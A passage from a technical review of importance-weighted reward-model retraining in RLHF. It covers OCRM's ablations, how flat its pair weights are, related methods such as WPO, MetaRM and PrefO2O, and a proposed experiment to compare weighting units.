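The 6.9B runs replaced PPO with a related algorithm, GRPO, which compares several responses to each prompt instead of training a value network.

The three-stage method beat PPO in every row. For Pythia 1B summaries, it led by 10.7 points, which is unlikely to be chance because the standard deviation between seeds is 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 for OCRM. The 28-point lead for Pythia 2.8B probably overstates the benefit, because PPO did worse there than with the smaller 1B model. On the chatbot task, the leads are only 3 to 4 points, from one run each.

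A gold reward model might resemble the reward models that imitate it more than a human judge would. To check this, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the gold model with GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, which labeled the training pairs and judged the final summaries. PPO won 57.0% of comparisons with the dataset's answers, the two-stage method won 62.9% and the three-stage method won 70.4%, so the advantage of the two- and three-stage methods doesn't depend on one particular judge.

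The policies' scores don't show whether the retrained reward models became more accurate on the current policy's pairs, though. The weights also don't target exactly the responses that PPO produced. The reference policy sampled the stored responses at a temperature of 1.0, while the policy in training sampled at 0.7, which makes likely tokens even likelier. The reward model was therefore scoring shifted responses from the first update, when every weight was 1.

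### Moving the KL reference

OCRM changes several things at once, so Ackermann and colleagues tested two of the changes separately. They trained Pythia 1B on summaries with a single seed and kept the first reward model throughout both runs.

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with a reset value network | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the moving KL reference | 67.5% | −7.71 |
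| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference alone produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points that separate PPO from the three-stage method. The two-stage method gained 1.1 points more than that, and the three-stage method 4.2 points more. Differences this small are hard to trust from one seed, because the two-stage method's win rate had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across seeds.

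The formula for the best policy explains much of the effect. In each stage, the best policy gives every response a probability proportional to its probability at the start of the stage times $e^{r/\beta}$. If every stage reached its best policy, the probabilities after three stages would be proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,(r_1+r_2+r_3)/\beta},$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the scores from the three reward models. This is the best policy for the average of the three scores with a KL penalty a third as strong. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.05, the effective value would be about 0.017.

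Part of OCRM's gain could therefore come from a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues checked this by running PPO with different values of $\beta$. Tuning $\beta$ improved PPO's gold score, but PPO didn't reach OCRM's score at any setting, even though they hadn't tuned $\beta$ for OCRM.

The averaging is harder to rule out. Reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds make somewhat different errors, and averaging the models cancels some of them. Ackermann and colleagues cite several papers in which groups of reward models gave better policies than single ones. OCRM's stages could benefit in the same way even if every weight were 1. A run that retrained the reward model at each stage without weights would settle this, but none of the ablations does that.

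Adding stages continued to raise the win rate for a while, to 74.4% with four stages and 74.9% with five in a longer single-seed run. The method also made outputs slightly less varied. Sets of 20 chatbot answers to the same question contained an average of 11.9 distinct meanings with PPO and 11.3 with the three-stage method.

### How large the weights were

The exact pair weights would have been too noisy to use with language models, so Ackermann and colleagues replaced them with

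$$\left(\frac{\rho}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\rho}\right)^{\eta},\qquad \rho = w(y_w)\,w(y_l),$$

with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.001$. The fraction can't exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10, and raising 10 to the power 0.001 gives 1.0023. No comparison could therefore count more than 0.23% above its ordinary weight. A pair that had become much rarer could count a little less. If its probability fell by a factor of $e^{40}$, its weight would be 0.96.

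In the long-answer example, raising the exact pair weights of 3.24, 0.36 and 0.04 to the power 0.001 changes them to 1.001, 0.999 and 0.997. Pairs of two long answers should make up 81% of the reweighted data, but their share stays at 25%.

In general, weights with this power match the training data to a distribution proportional to

$$q^*(y,y'\mid x)^{0.001}\;q(y,y'\mid x)^{0.999},$$

which lies a thousandth of the way from the old pairs to the current ones on a logarithmic scale. The guarantee that Ackermann and colleagues prove for their method concerns exact weights, so it doesn't cover these.

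They suggest a rule of thumb for the power. Their chatbot responses have 106 tokens each, and they describe a power of 0.001 as approximately the geometric mean of the tokens' density ratios. But a geometric mean over 106 tokens is a power of 1/106, or 0.0094, which is nine times larger. Since the ratio is for a pair, the mean could also be taken over both responses' 212 tokens, which gives 0.0047. The table shows the weight each power gives to a pair that has become $e^{40}$ times as probable, without the cap from $\alpha$.

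| Power | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact pair weight | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.03 | Largest power tested on language models | 3.32 |
| 0.0094 | Geometric mean over one response's tokens | 1.46 |
| 0.0047 | Geometric mean over both responses' tokens | 1.21 |
| 0.001 | Main experiments | 1.04 |

Ackermann and colleagues tested four powers without the cap, again with two stages, a slightly different version of Pythia 1B and one run each. The win rates were 74.3% for 0.001, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If the weights caused the gain, larger powers should have changed the win rate in a consistent direction, at least until noise dominated. Instead the win rates rose and fell by about 4 points, roughly what different seeds might produce. All four versions beat PPO, but they also had the moving KL reference and a retrained reward model.

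Weights this flat also barely reduce the effective sample size. If the policy has moved 20 nats from the reference and the log-ratios are normally distributed, as in the earlier calculation, the flattened weights would vary by less than 1% around their average, and the effective sample would be 99.99% of the actual one. With exact weights, it would be a single comparison. This may be why OCRM kept its lead over PPO when the researchers trained on smaller sets of comparisons. That result is little evidence of how well exact weights would work with less data.

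The runs therefore give no reason to prefer one unit over another. At this power, a single response whose probability has risen by a factor of $e^{20}$ would have a weight of 1.02, and a pair of such responses would have a weight of 1.04. A reward model would hardly change if a developer swapped one weight for the other.

### Policy probabilities without the reference

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) weights pairs by the current policy's probabilities alone. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) imagine sampling new pairs of responses from the current policy and keeping a pair only if a stored dataset already contains a label for it. They conclude that the kept pairs occur in proportion to $\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)$, so they multiply the DPO loss on each stored pair by this product.

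A new pair is kept only if the old policy, which produced the dataset, also wrote it, so the kept pairs reflect what both policies tend to write. The product is therefore a correct weight, up to a constant, only if the old policy was equally likely to write every response.

Zhou and colleagues trained on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by other models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities a developer usually can't compute. To reduce noise in the weights, they replaced each response's probability with the geometric mean over its tokens, then divided each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the current policy at that point. Typical outputs of the current policy therefore get a weight near 1. As a result, their method, WPO, gives a high weight to a phrase that the current policy and the model that wrote the response both use often, although its density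 ratio is 1.

The weights improved DPO in their tests. They used a benchmark of 805 instructions, where an automated judge compares answers with GPT-4-turbo's and corrects for length. Averaged over five seeds, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 24.4% of comparisons with the weights and 20.6% without, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model won 33.8% with the weights and 28.2% without. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, WPO beat DPO in only three of the six rows of the results table above, so the benefit may depend on the task and model.

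Zhou and colleagues also came closest to comparing pair weights with single-response weights. They trained one policy with the product of the winner's and loser's weights, one with only the winner's weight and one with only the loser's. The loser's weight did about as well as the product. The winner's weight always did worse than the product, and in most settings worse than unweighted DPO. They conclude that the loser should come from the current policy, and that this matters less for the winner. They attribute this to the different roles the two responses play in the loss, which pushes the policy towards the winner and away from the loser.

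Another possible explanation is the bias in one-sided weights. Weighting by the winner pushes the policy further towards whatever it already writes, while weighting by the loser works like an extra penalty against drift, which may do less harm.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test the mixed-pair weight, $(w(y_w)+w(y_l))/2$, which is the same whichever response won. Using it gives the average of the winner-only and loser-only losses, and they trained with each of those losses separately but never with the two together. They also trained a policy directly, so the result doesn't show how a separate reward model would respond.

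### Clipped ratios and confidence weights

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) accounts for the reference policy by multiplying the loss of DPO and similar methods by an importance ratio, clipped at a maximum value. In the paper's experiments, this reduced overoptimization, especially when regularization was weak and the policy could move furthest from the reference policy.

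Clipping distorts the weights much less than raising the ratios to the power of 0.001 does, if most ratios are moderate. In the long-answer example, clipping the exact pair weights at 2 would give pairs of two long answers 72% of the total weight, when the correct share is 81%. If most of the weight lies above the limit, as it would after a large drift, clipping also removes most of the correction. Like WPO, these methods have no separate reward model, so the result supports using ratios but doesn't show which unit is right for reward modeling.

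A robotics method applies weights to a reward model's Bradley-Terry loss, but for a different reason. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, want to train a robot on a new task without asking people about it. They compare pairs of new movements with labeled pairs from other tasks and give each new pair the label that its closest matches vote for. The weight on each pair is the product of two numbers:

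- The share of votes for the winning label.
- A similarity score, which is $e^{-d}$. Here $d$ is how badly a network trained on the old pairs reconstructs the new one, divided by the average error on the old pairs.

A pair whose winning label got 60% of the votes and whose reconstruction error was average would have a weight of 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22. The weight applies to the pair as a whole because the similarity score uses the difference between the two movements. It works in the opposite direction to an importance weight. The pairs already come from the current policy, and those most like the old data get the highest weight because their borrowed labels are more likely to be right.

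Wang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with five seeds each. Removing any component, including these weights, slowed learning, worsened the final result or did both. That supports discounting unreliable labels, but it has little bearing on covariate shift with reliable labels, where the weight should depend on how often a pair occurs.

### Using new responses without ratios

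Two other methods adapt the reward model using responses from the current policy, also without new human labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) train a reward model and a policy in the usual way, retrain the reward model using the policy's responses, and then train a new policy from the original fine-tuned model.

In the better of the two versions, the policy generates ten responses to each prompt, and a second model groups them by meaning. If the largest group contains at least half the responses, its highest-scoring member becomes the winner, and a random response from another group becomes the loser. The reward model is then trained on both the human comparisons and these artificial ones.

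Both responses in an artificial pair come from the current policy, so no density ratio is needed, however far the policy has moved. The labels are the weak point, because they agreed with a simulated annotator's labels 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also favor whatever the policy writes most often, which is the same kind of bias as weighting by the winner.

The policies improved slightly. On 805 test instructions, a simulated judge preferred the new policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 50.2% of the time, compared with 46.8% for PPO. With human labels and judges, the figures were 57.4% and 55.1%. Sampling error alone could explain these gaps. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the method and found that it did worse than PPO in three of four tests. For Pythia 1B summaries it averaged 57.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points between seeds.

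*MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the policy's new responses without labeling them. Before each training step, it temporarily adjusts the reward model to widen the gaps between its scores for new responses to the same prompt. It then computes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the old comparisons with the adjusted model and uses the gradient to update the original one. By the paper's analysis, this gives more influence to old comparisons that also help the model tell new responses apart.

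MetaRM therefore reweights each old labeled comparison indirectly. Unlike a covariate-shift weight, a comparison's influence depends on which response won, because reversing the label would make the comparison push the scores in the opposite direction.

Wider gaps are also not necessarily more accurate. Dou and colleagues observe that the reward model's scores for two responses from the same policy get closer together as training goes on, and they interpret this as the model losing its ability to tell responses apart. But the responses themselves may have become more alike, in which case the gaps should shrink and widening them would exaggerate small differences.

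Dou and colleagues reported large gains over several rounds of retraining the reward model and the policy. On a harmlessness dataset, human judges preferred the new policy's answers to those of the fine-tuned model in 48%, 63%, 72% and 68% of comparisons in successive rounds. For each of three datasets, Dou and colleagues then compared the policy from the best round with ordinary PPO. The new policy won 54% to 67% of the human comparisons and lost 5% to 27%, with the rest tied.

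Each evaluation used 100 prompts, and choosing the best round after seeing the results favors the method. More importantly, the PPO baseline had no extra rounds. As with OCRM, a fair control would repeat the same rounds with ordinary reward models.

### A run that would compare the units

None of these studies compares reward models that differ only in whether the weight is assigned to the prompt, the response or the pair, and no independent replication of OCRM seems to have appeared. A researcher could run both the comparison and the replication with the data and models that Ackermann and colleagues used.

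The first step would be to train one policy in the usual way and stop while the exact weights are still usable. Under the log-normal approximation, a KL divergence of 0.8 nats leaves about 11,000 effective comparisons out of 278,496 with the product weight and 94,000 with the mixed-pair weight. At a larger divergence, the researcher could flatten each kind of weight until they all left the same effective sample size, so that no unit did better merely because its weights were less noisy.

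The next step would be to train six kinds of reward model from the same starting point:

| Training data | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Old comparisons | 1 | Control for retraining alone |
| Old comparisons | $p^*(x)/p(x)$ | Correct the prompts only |
| Old comparisons | $\big(w(y)+w(y')\big)/2$ | Match mixed pairs |
| Old comparisons | $w(y)\,w(y')$ | Match two current responses |
| Old comparisons | $w(y_w)$ | Measure the bias from weighting by the winner |
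| New comparisons from the current policy | 1 | Estimate the most that weighting could achieve |

Dropping the winner's weight would save a sixth of the cost, but including it is a useful check that the experiment can detect a bias when theory predicts one. The weight $w(y)$ for one response chosen at random does not need its own row, because it has the same expected loss as the mixed-pair weight and more noise.

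The prompts would have to change as well, or the prompt weight would always be 1. The old comparisons could contain 80% Reddit posts and 20% news articles, and the target 40% and 60%. Testing the prompt shift, the policy shift and both together would show whether the prompt ratio and the pair ratio each correct their own shift. The combined test would also need the product of the two ratios as a weight.

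The gold model would then score new responses, and the researcher would compare true and predicted reward gaps on two test sets, one of independent pairs from the current policy and one of mixed pairs. If the theory is right and the reward model is misspecified, the product weight should do best on the first set and the mixed-pair weight on the second. If the control does as well as either, the pair weight is unlikely to explain OCRM's gains.

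Finally, the researcher would continue training the policy with each reward model, keeping the KL reference and value-network reset the same, and compare gold scores at equal KL divergence. If win rates vary by 2 points between seeds, the researcher would need about 16 runs per weight for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. At the speeds Ackermann and colleagues report, training all six reward models with 16 seeds each would take about 83 hours on eight GPUs. Adding one stage of policy training to each run would bring the total to about two weeks.
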